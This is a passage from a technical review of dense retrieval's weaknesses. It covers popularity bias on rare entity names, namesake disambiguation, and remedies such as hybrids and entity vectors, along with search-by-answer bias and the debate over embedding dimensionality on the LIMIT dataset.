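DPR could be failing because the names are unfamiliar or because the question patterns are. To test the first explanation, Sciavolino and colleagues ranked entities by the number of Wikipedia links pointing to them and divided them into eight groups with roughly equal total numbers of links. The top group therefore holds a few famous entities, and the bottom group holds many obscure ones. DPR did well on the most famous entities, but its accuracy fell quickly as entities became rarer, while BM25's changed much less. Researchers call this popularity bias. DPR also generally did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions than on randomly chosen ones.

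To test the effect of question patterns, the researchers fine-tuned DPR (trained it further) on up to 8,000 questions of a single type. No word from the training facts appeared in the test facts, so DPR couldn't succeed by memorising names. They also tried updating only one of the two encoders. The table gives top-20 accuracy.

| Retriever | Birthplace | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
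| DPR before fine-tuning | 25.4% | 70.0% | 54.1% |
| Both encoders fine-tuned | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Only the passage encoder fine-tuned | 72.8% | 84.2% | 78.0% |
| Only the question encoder fine-tuned | 45.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| BM25 | 75.3% | 85.0% | 72.6% |

Fine-tuning the retriever nearly tripled its accuracy on birthplace questions about people whose names were not in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy was just as high, at 74.7%, when the retriever was trained on "What is the birthplace of [E]?" and tested on "Where was [E] born?", so the gain didn't depend on exact wording. A network of this size can evidently encode an unfamiliar name in its vector. DPR's original training probably did little to develop this ability, because the topic alone is often enough to find the right passage for a popular subject.

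Most of the fault on birthplaces lies with the passage encoder, since retraining it alone recovers nearly the whole gain. The dot product suggests why. For a question vector $q$ and two passage vectors $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference between the two scores is

$$q^\top p_1-q^\top p_2=q^\top(p_1-p_2)$$

If two passages have almost the same vector, their scores are almost equal for any question vector of ordinary length, and small accidental differences determine which passage ranks higher. When Sciavolino and colleagues plotted passage vectors in two dimensions, the passages that answer birthplace questions formed a tight cluster before fine-tuning and were spread out afterwards. Such plots can distort distances, but this one agrees with the accuracy figures.

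Results for questions about headquarters also fit this diagnosis. Retraining the passage encoder alone recovered the whole gain, while retraining the question encoder alone raised accuracy by less than 3 points. The evidence is weaker for questions about creators, where retraining the question encoder alone reached 73.4%, close to the 78.0% from retraining the passage encoder alone.

### Shared names

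A retriever can also fail on a name it represents well when several entities share it. For example, one Abe Lincoln was a US president and another was a jazz trombonist. The question "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" contains enough information to identify the trombonist, but the retriever has to use the rest of the question as well as the name.

Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, built test sets for this problem and called them AmbER, for "ambiguous entity retrieval". Each set satisfies three conditions:

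- All its questions are about entities that share a name.
- It includes both the most popular entity with that name, judged by Wikipedia page views in October 2019, and less popular ones.
- Each question contains enough detail to identify one entity. "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" fails this condition because it applies to every Abe Lincoln.

The third condition makes AmbER a fair test. A correct result for President Lincoln shows little by itself, since a retriever that always returned the most famous Lincoln would also get it right. EntityQuestions doesn't impose this condition. AmbER has 2,093 sets about people and 5,237 about other things, such as Apple the company, Apple the band and the film *The Apple*.

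The table covers AmbER's questions about people. TF-IDF retrieves articles by matching words, and BLINK and Bootleg are entity linkers, programs that decide which Wikipedia article a name refers to. The last two columns show how often a namesake's article ranked above the right one.

| Retriever | Right article first, most popular namesake | Right article first, other namesakes | Wrong namesake ranked higher, most popular | Wrong namesake ranked higher, others |
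|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

All four retrievers did worse on the less popular namesakes, even TF-IDF, which has no training data from which to learn which entities are popular. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues suggest that popular entities have longer articles, which repeat the question's words more often.

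TF-IDF and DPR have almost the same accuracy on the less popular people, but they fail differently. DPR ranked a wrong article first for 92% of these questions, and that article could have been about a namesake for at most 27% of them. For at least 65%, DPR's first result was therefore about something with a different name, which is again the problem of the badly placed passage. TF-IDF usually finds the right name but picks the wrong person. DPR did far better than TF-IDF on AmbER's non-human entities, where it is often clear from the question whether it concerns a film or a song, scoring 36.2% overall against 13.9%.

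People find these questions easy. Seven volunteers saw about 120 of them, each with three articles on entities of the same name, and picked the right article 100% of the time for questions about people and 97.9% of the time for questions about other entities. DPR's accuracy was 69.1% and 68.3%, respectively. Retrieval was a bigger obstacle than the reader network. On a 100-point measure of word overlap with the reference answer, the reader scored 85.1 for popular non-human entities and 81.8 for the other non-human entities when it received the right article. When it received DPR's top 20 articles instead, the scores fell to 31.3 and 20.4.

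Exact name matching doesn't reliably distinguish people who share a name, and newer systems have the same problem. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) tests a system in which a language model writes database queries. When asked about Monica Lozano, the system listed companies including Mondelez and Ternium, which are connected to Mariano and Santiago Lozano instead. The reliable fix is a unique identifier for each person, but users rarely type one.

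When several people share a name, better retrieval can't determine which one the user meant. *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example about the birthplace of "Paul Walker". The retrieved material pointed to Balwyn and Colac in Australia and to Shrewsbury in England, and one answer treated the two Australian places as birthplaces of a single Walker. The system has to ask the user which Walker they meant or answer for each.

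### Finding badly placed entities in advance

Researchers use the questions in EntityQuestions and AmbER to find retrieval failures. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) try to identify, before anyone asks about them, the entities that a retriever will miss. Their measure is called the Retrieval Probability Score (RPS).

They drew a random sample of seven million Wikidata entries, kept those with an English Wikipedia article and represented each entity by the article's first paragraph. For a target entity, they collected the entities that Wikidata links directly to it. For Furset, these might include Askvoll and jazz. Each related entity then served as a query, for which the retriever encoded the first paragraph of the related entity's own article. The target's paragraph competed against 799 paragraphs about random entities with no direct Wikidata link to the query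 entity. If $T_x$ is the set of entities related to target $x$, then

$$\text{RPS}_k(x)=\frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{t\in T_x}\text{Hit}_k(x,t)$$

where $\text{Hit}_k(x,t)$ is 1 if the target ranks among the first $k$ of the 800 candidates for query $t$, and 0 otherwise. If Furset had five related entities and his paragraph reached the top 50 for two of them, his score would be 0.4.

Ordering the 800 candidates at random would place the target in the top 50 about 6% of the time (50/800). Contriever, a dense retriever from 2022, averaged about 11%. Taghavi and colleagues correctly describe this as a failure in nearly 90% of the opportunities, and random ordering would fail in about 94%. Contriever was therefore less than twice as good as chance at ranking related entities above unrelated ones. ReasonIR-8B, a larger model trained for queries that require reasoning, did considerably better.

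Taghavi and colleagues then trained a small model for each of eight retrievers to predict an entity's RPS from its embedding. Training uses measured scores from the ranking experiment, but the trained model needs only the embedding, so an engineer could check a new document before adding it to the index. On entities the models hadn't seen, the correlation between predicted and measured scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 and was highest for Qwen3-Embedding, so entities with low scores evidently occupy recognisable regions of the vector space.

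They also sorted entities into low, middle and high bands, and the predictions were right for 66% to 80% of them. With many retrievers, though, most entities are in the low band, so guessing "low" every time would also score well. When all three bands are weighted equally, the Contriever predictor's recall was about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing.

It's unclear how well RPS predicts performance on real questions. Its queries are encyclopaedia paragraphs about related things, but someone who wants Furset's birthplace wouldn't type in a description of Askvoll. Two entities can also be linked in Wikidata without one's paragraph being a good search result for the other's. The opening paragraph on jazz, for example, has no particular reason to lead to Furset. For many models, Taghavi and colleagues average the embedding over the words of the entity's name instead of using the vector that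 an ordinary index would store, which may lower the scores of models not trained for this. But the random competitors make the test easier than a real search, where Furset's passage has to beat those of thousands of other musicians. The score is best treated as a warning that certain embeddings are hard to reach, and the 11% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often Contriever answers users' questions.

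### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning DPR on birthplace questions greatly improved its accuracy on them, but its top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%, below BM25's 64.4%. Its average accuracy over all 24 relations rose only from 49.7% to 56.2%, so the training did little for questions about other relations, such as spouses or schools.

Sciavolino and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by mixing Natural Questions into the new training data. Accuracy on Natural Questions then fell only to 70.8%, but accuracy on birthplaces dropped to 52.0%. The average over all relations dropped to 47.4%, slightly lower than before any fine-tuning. The mixtures for headquarters and creators did not raise the overall average either.

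Using a separate question encoder for each relation and one fixed passage index worked better. The average rose from 45.1% to 61.6% with passage vectors from an encoder trained on Natural Questions, and from 59.3% to 68.4% with vectors from one trained on PAQ, a large collection of machine-written questions about Wikipedia passages. BM25 still scored higher, at 72.0%, without any training. This approach also requires a program to recognise the type of each incoming question, which is easy with 24 templates but much harder with questions from real users.

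### Adding word matching

A hybrid retriever searches a BM25 index and a dense index and combines the two scores. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues, 2021) reports that a hybrid of DPR and BM25 reached a top-20 accuracy of 73.3% on EntityQuestions, compared with 56.6% for DPR and 70.8% for BM25. Most of that performance comes from BM25. The hybrid also beat DPR on Natural Questions, by 82.6% to 79.5%, so adding BM25 helped with both kinds of question.

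Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues tested whether a dense retriever could do the word matching itself. They took 37 million sentences from Wikipedia and gave each to BM25 as a question. They then trained a second pair of encoders with DPR's usual loss, treating BM25's top ten passages as correct and five low-ranked ones as wrong. This dense imitation of BM25 reached 68.4% on EntityQuestions. Like BM25, it ignored word order. Shuffling the words of each question in Natural Questions lowered DPR's accuracy from 77.4% to 69.4%, while the imitation's accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 60.8%.

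The complete system, SPAR, joins the imitation's vector to DPR's, so that a passage's score is

$$\text{sim}_{\text{SPAR}}(q,p)=\text{sim}_{\text{DPR}}(q,p)+\mu\,\text{sim}_{\text{imitation}}(q,p)$$

with the weight $\mu$ chosen on development questions. SPAR scored 73.6% on EntityQuestions, and 74.0% when the imitation trained on PAQ's questions. A longer vector doesn't explain the gain, because joining two ordinary DPR models gave 79.8% on Natural Questions while SPAR gave 82.2%.

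At least for Wikipedia, what a dense retriever's vectors contain depends heavily on the training objective. The imitation has vectors of the same length as DPR's, yet it came within 2.4 points of BM25 on questions full of rare names. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, therefore seems to overstate the problem when it calls the weakness on rare names intrinsic to the geometry of dense retrieval.

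The practical case for SPAR over a simple hybrid is modest. SPAR needs only one index, and a search takes about 20 milliseconds compared with 58 for the hybrid. But training the imitation took three days on 64 GPUs, and joining the vectors roughly doubles the size of the index, to 52 GB for the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO compared with 27 GB for the hybrid. Adding the two vectors instead of joining them avoids the extra storage but loses about one point of accuracy on Natural Questions. Neither version has a specific way to separate namesakes, and TF-IDF's results on AmbER suggest that more word matching could make that problem worse.

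### Adding knowledge about entities

Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, give the retriever a separate vector for each of 7.2 million Wikipedia entities. To compute an entity's vector, they find passages that link to it, blank out its name, use BERT to encode each blank as a vector, and average those vectors. The result summarises the contexts in which the entity appears.

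A dictionary built from Wikipedia's links maps each name in a question or passage to all its candidate entities. An extra layer on top of BERT weighs the candidates' vectors against the rest of the text and adds them to the embedding. New entities can be added to the dictionary without retraining the encoders.

With DPR's training data, this design raised top-20 accuracy on EntityQuestions from 56.8% to 69.4% and on Natural Questions from 79.3% to 80.7%. It performed about as well as BM25 on rare entities and substantially better on common ones.

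One control experiment suggests that the name "entity knowledge" is slightly misleading. Replacing the 7.2 million vectors with random numbers, which contain no knowledge about the entities, still gave 64.9%. About two thirds of the gain therefore seems to come from giving each entity a distinct tag in both the question and the passage, which works like a shared word in BM25, and the remaining third from the information in the vectors about the entity.

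The method can't help with an entity that is missing from the dictionary, such as a private person or a company's unreleased product, unless someone adds it. Yamada and colleagues tested it only in English and with Wikipedia. Weighing every candidate for a name could in principle help with same-named entities, but they didn't report results on AmbER.

### Adding descriptions to the documents

Taghavi and colleagues change the documents and leave the retriever as it is. Their system, ARGUS, finds the names in each document, predicts their RPS and flags any name that scores below 0.3. It looks up each flagged name in Wikipedia with BM25 and takes two opening paragraphs. It then either appends each paragraph to a separate copy of the document or has a language model work short explanations into a single copy. ARGUS indexes the new copies alongside the original.

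Appending paragraphs raised the average score of eight retrievers by 3.4 points on BRIGHT, 6.8 on ImpliRet and 1.7 on RAR-b. All three benchmarks test queries that require reasoning and are scored from 0 to 100. Qwen3-Embedding, for example, rose from 10.8 to 16.6 on BRIGHT. ARGUS has no published score on EntityQuestions, so it's hard to compare with the other remedies.

With the retriever BGE-M3 on ImpliRet, describing only the flagged names worked better than describing every name. It raised the score from 21.1 to 36.2, compared with 31.4 for describing every name and 21.7 for adding random paragraphs. But the flagging isn't very selective. On BRIGHT, BGE-M3's predictor flagged 95% of all names, or 0.96 per document. With two extra copies per flagged name, the index nearly triples in size. When Taghavi and colleagues limited the extra copies to 20% of the original number of documents,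 the ImpliRet score rose only from 21.1 to 21.8.

The language-model version adds only one copy per document, but it lowered the ImpliRet score of another retriever, Jina-v3, from 17.9 to 16.4. Both versions also depend on Wikipedia having an article on the right entity. Because ARGUS looks up only the name, a document about the trombonist could receive a description of the president.

### Newer embedding models

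The table compares remedies and newer retrievers by top-20 accuracy. The first two rows and the last five come from Yamada and colleagues. They also tested bge-base and e5-base, two general-purpose embedding models about as large as DPR's encoders but with much more training.

| Retriever | EntityQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 56.8% | 79.3% |
| BM25 | 71.2% | 59.1% |
| DPR and BM25 combined | 73.3% | 82.6% |
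| SPAR, imitation trained on Wikipedia sentences | 73.6% | 83.0% |
| DPR with entity vectors | 69.4% | 80.7% |
| DPR starting from RetroMAE | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| bge-base | 71.0% | 82.3% |
| e5-base | 72.4% | 86.2% |
| bge-base with entity vectors | 76.8% | 82.4% |

The large gap of 2021 between dense retrieval and BM25 has closed on average. The model e5-base slightly exceeds BM25 on EntityQuestions with no special treatment of names. Starting DPR from RetroMAE, a version of BERT with extra pre-training for retrieval, gained 14 points with the same questions and passages. The 49.7% therefore no longer describes dense retrieval in general. The averages may still hide poor results on the rarest names, and adding entity vectors to bge-base gained almost 6 points, which suggests that the model still lacked some information about entities.

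Nobody appears to have published EntityQuestions scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, such as Qwen3-Embedding and Gemini Embedding. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) evaluated retrievers built from large language models on 30 datasets, but not on EntityQuestions. They found these models more robust to misspellings than older BERT-style retrievers, but still vulnerable to synonym substitution.

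The closest evidence comes from *LELA* (2026), where the task is to match a name to the right entity from a list of candidates. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding placed the right entity in its top ten 89.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% for BM25. This is encouraging, but choosing from a prepared list is much easier than searching millions of passages.

Other results from 2026 suggest that popularity still skews retrieval. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) examines 50 multi-passage questions that both a dense retriever and an improved version of it had missed. In about 30% of them, passages about popular entities had displaced the right one. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) reports a related preference for passages containing the answer that the model already associates with the question. The newest retrievers in that study, two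 sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, also showed this preference.

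## What vector similarity measures, and how it differs from relevance

A passage is relevant to a question if its content gives someone looking for the answer a reason to read it. A similarity score is only a dot product, which training has made higher for passages that annotators marked as relevant. The score is therefore a prediction of how annotators would mark a passage, and it is least reliable for questions and texts unlike those in the training data.

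The question "Where was Arve Moen Bergset born?" closely resembles "Where was Arve Furset born?" but does not help answer it. Relevance also depends on the user's purpose. One part of BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning, treats two programming problems as relevant to each other if they share a technique, even if their subjects differ. Someone collecting problems about chess might consider the same two problems unrelated. A user can state the purpose in the question, but that does not change the passage's vector.

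### A preference for the expected answer

The language model inside a retriever has learned many facts, so it can associate a question with a particular answer before any search. Avigad and colleagues tested whether this association affects the ranking, an effect they call search-by-answer bias.

Their tests use facts such as (Mukul Roy, country of citizenship, India). For each fact they drew an alternative of the same kind, in this case Bulgaria. They then attached the base model's word-prediction layer to the retriever and compared the probabilities it gave the two countries as the missing word in "Mukul Roy is a citizen of ...":

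$$x=\log p(\text{India})-\log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

They kept only facts with a positive $x$, where the model predicts the recorded answer, and sampled 1,000 of them for each of eight retrievers.

In the first test, called object contrast, the question is "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?" and the candidates are "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both sentences have the right person and the right relation, so if the score depended only on those, the India sentence would score higher about half the time. The second test, relation–object conflict, pairs the Bulgaria sentence with "Mukul Roy died in India", which names the expected country but isn't about citizenship. A retriever that ranked sentences by whether they address the question would never rank that sentence first.

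The table shows five of the retrievers. The other three, all versions of a model called Spider, fall within the same ranges.

| Retriever | Object contrast: correlation with $x$ | Expected answer ranked first (no bias: 50%) | Conflict: correlation with $x$ | Wrong relation ranked first (ideal: 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
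| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 4 billion parameters | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

The more likely an answer is under the base model, the more the score shifts towards the sentence that contains it. The effect is moderate in the first test, where $x$ explains 4% to 27% of the variation in score differences (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52), and weaker in the second, where it explains 2% to 9%. The effect seems to come from the base model, since the correlations are about as high when $x$ is computed from the network before retrieval training.

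The percentages in the last column call for more caution than the correlations because they depend heavily on the template sentences. For questions about birthplaces, where the competing sentence might say that the person died or worked in the expected town, the largest Qwen3 model ranked the wrong relation first in 41% of cases and the 4-billion-parameter model in only 4%. For questions about where an organisation has its headquarters, the figures were 88% and 31%. Some competing sentences also come close to answering the question, because a body with its headquarters in a district is probably located there. All the candidates are single short sentences, and the test includes only answers that the tokenizer treats as one unit, which excludes most people and most small places.

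The Mukul Roy example also has a simpler reading, though the practical result is the same. An Indian name may be close to "India" in the vector space whether or not the model encodes anything about this man's citizenship, and $x$ can't distinguish encoded facts from loose association.

Preferring the India sentence matters when a question has several right answers or when the facts have changed since training. Otherwise, it does no harm if the sentence is true. To test the first case, Avigad and colleagues used QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many correct answers, and searched ordinary passages instead of templates. All the retrievers ranked evidence for the answer the model's training favored above evidence for equally correct answers.

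### Missed details in short texts

An embedding can fail to capture the main point of a text, even a single sentence. In *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) built a test called CapRetrieval from 3,024 captions of photographs and screenshots and 404 short Chinese search phrases. They graded every caption against every phrase, giving 2 to a caption that almost certainly shows what the phrase searches for, 1 to a likely or closely related one, and 0 to the rest. Because they graded every pair, the test avoids the false negatives found in MS MARCO.

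On MTEB's 0-to-100 ranking score, the embedding models scored between 76 and 87, and BM25 scored 67. People scored 98 on a sample. Larger models did not always score higher. A GTE model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 79.7, while another GTE model with 1.5 billion scored 77.4.

A search for "purple flower" returned captions about purple butterflies, and "shoe" returned a cardboard box with a do-not-step symbol ahead of captions that mention shoes. In both cases the caption shares part of the query's meaning, but the score can't show that the missing part is essential. Models also missed captions containing the exact search term. On phrases naming a single entity, BM25 beat a small embedding model called BGE on 40% of queries and lost on 28%, although BGE did clearly better overall. *Dense X Retrieval* (2023) gives an English example in which a question about Super Bowl 50 retrieved a passage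 about Super Bowl 5.

Fine-tuning fixed much of this but lowered scores on other tests. Xu and colleagues had a language model write keywords and summaries for other captions and trained BGE on them, which raised its score from 78.9 to 91.8. Its score fell from 64.6 to 60.2 on a test of product titles and from 69.9 to 65.2 on video titles. They attribute the drops to a loss of emphasis, which was worst after training on keywords alone. In a search for the Chinese edition of the second season of *Alone*, a survival series, such a model could match "Season 2" and "Chinese" but give too little weight to the series title. One vector has to record both the details and which of them matter most, a problem they call the granularity dilemma.

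### How many numbers a vector needs

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked whether one vector per text is enough even in principle in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Users can combine conditions freely, as in "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", so almost any group of documents could be the right result for some query. A collection of $n$ documents contains $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups of size $k$. A vector index can return a group only if some query vector gives every document in the group a higher score than every document outside it.

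Their theorem requires some room for error as well. All vectors have length 1, and every relevant document must outscore every irrelevant one by at least $2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. If every group of $k$ documents is to be retrievable in this way, the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

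The proof counts how many question vectors fit into the space. Take two different groups, with question vectors $u$ and $u'$. Some document $a$ belongs only to the first group and some document $b$ only to the second. The vector $u$ must score $a$ above $b$ by $2\gamma$, and $u'$ must score $b$ above $a$ by $2\gamma$. Adding the two conditions gives

$$(u-u')^{\top}(v_a-v_b)\ge 4\gamma$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the documents' vectors. Since $v_a-v_b$ has a length of at most 2, $u$ and $u'$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around all the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions the large ball has $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ times the volume of a small one, which limits how many question vectors there can be.

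For 100 documents, $k=2$ and a margin of 0.1, there are 4,950 possible pairs and the right-hand side is $11^d$. This equals 1,331 in three dimensions and 14,641 in four, so at least four dimensions are needed.

The bound grows slowly with the size of the corpus and quickly with the size of the groups. For ten million documents, it is 14 dimensions for pairs, 521 for groups of 100 and 4,257 for groups of 1,000, which is slightly more than the 4,096 dimensions of the largest current embeddings. The formula requires at least eight dimensions for a question like Furset's, which needs one passage out of DPR's 21 million, and DPR has 768. The theorem therefore limits retrieval of long lists of documents, but it doesn't explain why DPR fails to find Furset's birthplace.

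Weller and colleagues suspected that retrieval needs many more dimensions in practice. To test this, they adjusted the vectors directly, without using any text, until every pair of documents was retrievable. With 18 dimensions, this worked for up to 99 documents, so 100 documents needed 19 dimensions instead of four. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would fail beyond about four million documents.

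That extrapolation hasn't held up well. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, repeated the experiment with a different loss, the sigmoid loss common in models that match images with text. The number of dimensions needed for pairs stayed close to five almost regardless of the number of documents, so much of the trend had come from the training method.

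### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 invented profiles that list what people like, such as "Jon likes Apples". Its 1,000 questions all have the form "Who likes X?", and exactly two profiles answer each one. The answers all come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the questions cover almost every pair. A small version contains only those 46 profiles.

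The table gives recall in the first 2, 10 or 100 results. Promptriever is an embedding model trained to follow instructions, and GTE-ModernColBERT stores several vectors per text. The last row gives the recall for a random order.

| Retriever | 46 profiles, first 2 | 46 profiles, first 10 | 50,000 profiles, first 2 | 50,000 profiles, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 97.8% | 100% | 85.7% | 93.6% |
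| GTE-ModernColBERT | 83.5% | 97.6% | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever | 54.3% | 90.0% | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 33.7% | 72.4% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 19.0% | 52.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Random order | 4.3% | 21.7% | 0.004% | 0.2% |

A child could answer these questions from the profiles, but none of the single-vector models reached 20% in the full version. Scores on BEIR, an older collection of retrieval tests, did not predict these low scores. Qwen3-Embedding had the highest BEIR average of the six single-vector models but the second-lowest LIMIT score.

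BM25 does so well on LIMIT because the question and the profile use the same word for the item. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below those of most single-vector models, while Qwen3-Embedding's fell by 39%. LIMIT is therefore a poor argument for going back to word matching alone, though it supports the hybrids that helped on EntityQuestions.

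### The reply: five dimensions are enough

The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper used sign rank, the smallest number of dimensions in which the dot product can be positive for every relevant question-document pair and negative for every other pair, with no minimum margin between the two. They suggested that embedding models might do poorly on LIMIT because its sign rank was too high for them.

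S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, replied in March 2026 that it is at most five. If no question has more than $k$ relevant documents, $2k+1$ dimensions always suffice, however large the corpus. The construction, which goes back to work by the mathematician Noga Alon and colleagues, is short enough to give for $k=2$. Number the documents and give document $j$ the vector $(1, j, j^2, j^3, j^4)$. A question vector then consists of five coefficients, and its dot product with document $j$ is the value of a polynomial at $j$. If documents 3 and 7 are relevant, we can choose

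$$G(x)=-(x-2.5)(x-3.5)(x-6.5)(x-7.5)$$

which is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. Each relevant document needs at most two changes of sign, so $k$ of them need a polynomial of degree $2k$, which has $2k+1$ coefficients.

This refutes the sign-rank explanation of LIMIT, but nobody could build a search engine this way. Documents 3 and 7 score about 3.9, while document 50,000 scores about −6 × 10¹⁸. Once the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the gap between relevant and irrelevant documents almost vanishes. Bangachev and colleagues derived the margin that the construction guarantees, which is about 7 × 10⁻²¹ for pairs among 50,000 documents. A four-byte floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, so rounding would destroy the ranking.

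In the current version of their paper, Weller and colleagues accept that sign rank depends only on $k$, move the sign-rank argument to an appendix and replace it with the margin theorem. This theorem is compatible with the $2k+1$ result. For all pairs among 50,000 documents, it requires nine dimensions at a margin of 0.1, but with five dimensions it still allows a margin of up to about 0.015. The $2k+1$ result shows that a correct ranking exists for a fixed list of known questions if the score differences can be arbitrarily small. The margin theorem gives a minimum number of dimensions for rankings that can tolerate some error, and it applies only where every group of $k$ documents has to be retrievable. Neither result shows that 1,024 or 4,096 dimensions are too few for LIMIT.

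Bangachev and colleagues show that the best possible margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, however many dimensions the vectors have, and that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is necessary and sufficient to get close to it. Good separation therefore needs only slightly more dimensions as the corpus size $n$ grows, at least for vectors that can be chosen freely.

Real encoders have to compute their vectors from text. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured how much worse this makes retrieval. They kept the document vectors of existing models fixed and used the known correct documents to calculate the best possible vector for each question. On LIMIT, these vectors retrieved both relevant profiles every time, with the index of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding and even with that of DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions.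 The models' own question vectors found 1.5% and 0.2% of the relevant profiles, respectively. On 17 of 20 datasets, the best possible score was above 95% for both indexes.

This is the most direct evidence in the dispute, and it places the failure in the step that turns the question into a vector. However, the result is a generous upper bound because the calculation used the answers. Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good question encoder can exist but be practically impossible to learn with methods that use only averages over the training data. In their contrived example, the right documents depend on whether the question contains an odd or even number of certain keywords.

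### Unfamiliar texts and crowded indexes

S and colleagues attribute LIMIT's difficulty mainly to domain shift, a difference between the test material and what the models saw in training. Few real documents resemble LIMIT's profiles, which list 48 unrelated likes. Weller and colleagues had tested this explanation by fine-tuning a model on similar questions about other items, and its first ten results still included at most 2.8% of the relevant profiles. However, S and colleagues report that fine-tuning the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model raised its score from about 1% to 40%.

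Part of that rise is probably misleading. In one of their experiments, the model trained on 800 of LIMIT's questions and tested on the other 200 found 4.8% of the relevant profiles in its first two results, 18% in its first ten and 100% in its first fifty. Returning the 46 core profiles in random order would give 4.3%, 21.7% and 100%. The model had evidently learned which people appear in answers, but almost nothing about what each person likes. Wikum and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3 model, which found 6.8% in its first two results, may have learned much the same.

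A better test used a model trained on the same questions with 50,000 newly written profiles, so remembering particular people was no help. Recall in the first ten results still rose from 1.2% to 38.9% on the original LIMIT, which is good evidence that unfamiliar material accounts for part of the failure. But fine-tuning on LIMIT's own profiles lowered the model's recall in the first 100 results on MS MARCO from 63% to 38%, and the fine-tuned model found nothing in a version of LIMIT with different items.

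Crowding is the second part of their explanation. Each irrelevant passage has a small chance of outscoring the right one, so a larger corpus is likely to contain more passages that do. If the chance is one in a million, a corpus of 5,000 passages will almost never contain one, but DPR's 21 million passages will contain 21 on average, enough to push the right passage out of the top 20. On LIMIT, Gemini Embedding's recall in the first ten results was 72.4% with 46 profiles and 3.5% with 50,000, although the questions and the relevant profiles were the same. Recall in the first ten results also dropped on ordinary text, by roughly 20%, when S and colleagues added a million MS MARCO passages to SciFact, a collection of about 5,000 scientific abstracts. According to earlier work that Taghavi and colleagues cite, dense retrieval deteriorates faster than word-based retrieval as an index grows.

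S and colleagues describe the risk by the distance between the average scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, measured in standard deviations of the irrelevant scores:

$$G=\frac{\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}}{\sigma_{-}}$$

The chance that an irrelevant document outscores the relevant one falls roughly exponentially with $G^2$. In their toy model, each item is a random $D$-dimensional vector, and a profile's embedding is the rescaled sum of its $\ell$ item vectors. For a question about one item, $G$ is then about $\sqrt{D/\ell}$, so retrieval errors become more likely as profiles list more items, because each item contributes less to the embedding, and less likely as the number of dimensions grows.

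With 1,024 dimensions and 48 items, $G$ would be 4.6. Only about two irrelevant profiles in a million would outscore a relevant profile with an average score, so even this crude scheme should do well on LIMIT. But the real model with 1,024 dimensions retrieved only 2.7% of the relevant profiles in its first 100 results. Crowding explains why results get worse as a corpus grows, but the toy model doesn't explain why trained encoders separate the items so much worse than random vectors would.

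### Several vectors per text

A multi-vector retriever keeps one vector for each word or word fragment instead of compressing the whole text into one. ColBERT, from 2020, established the approach. Its score compares every question vector $q_i$ with every passage vector $p_j$, keeps the best match for each $q_i$ and adds these up:

$$\text{score}(q,p)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;q_i^{\top}p_j$$

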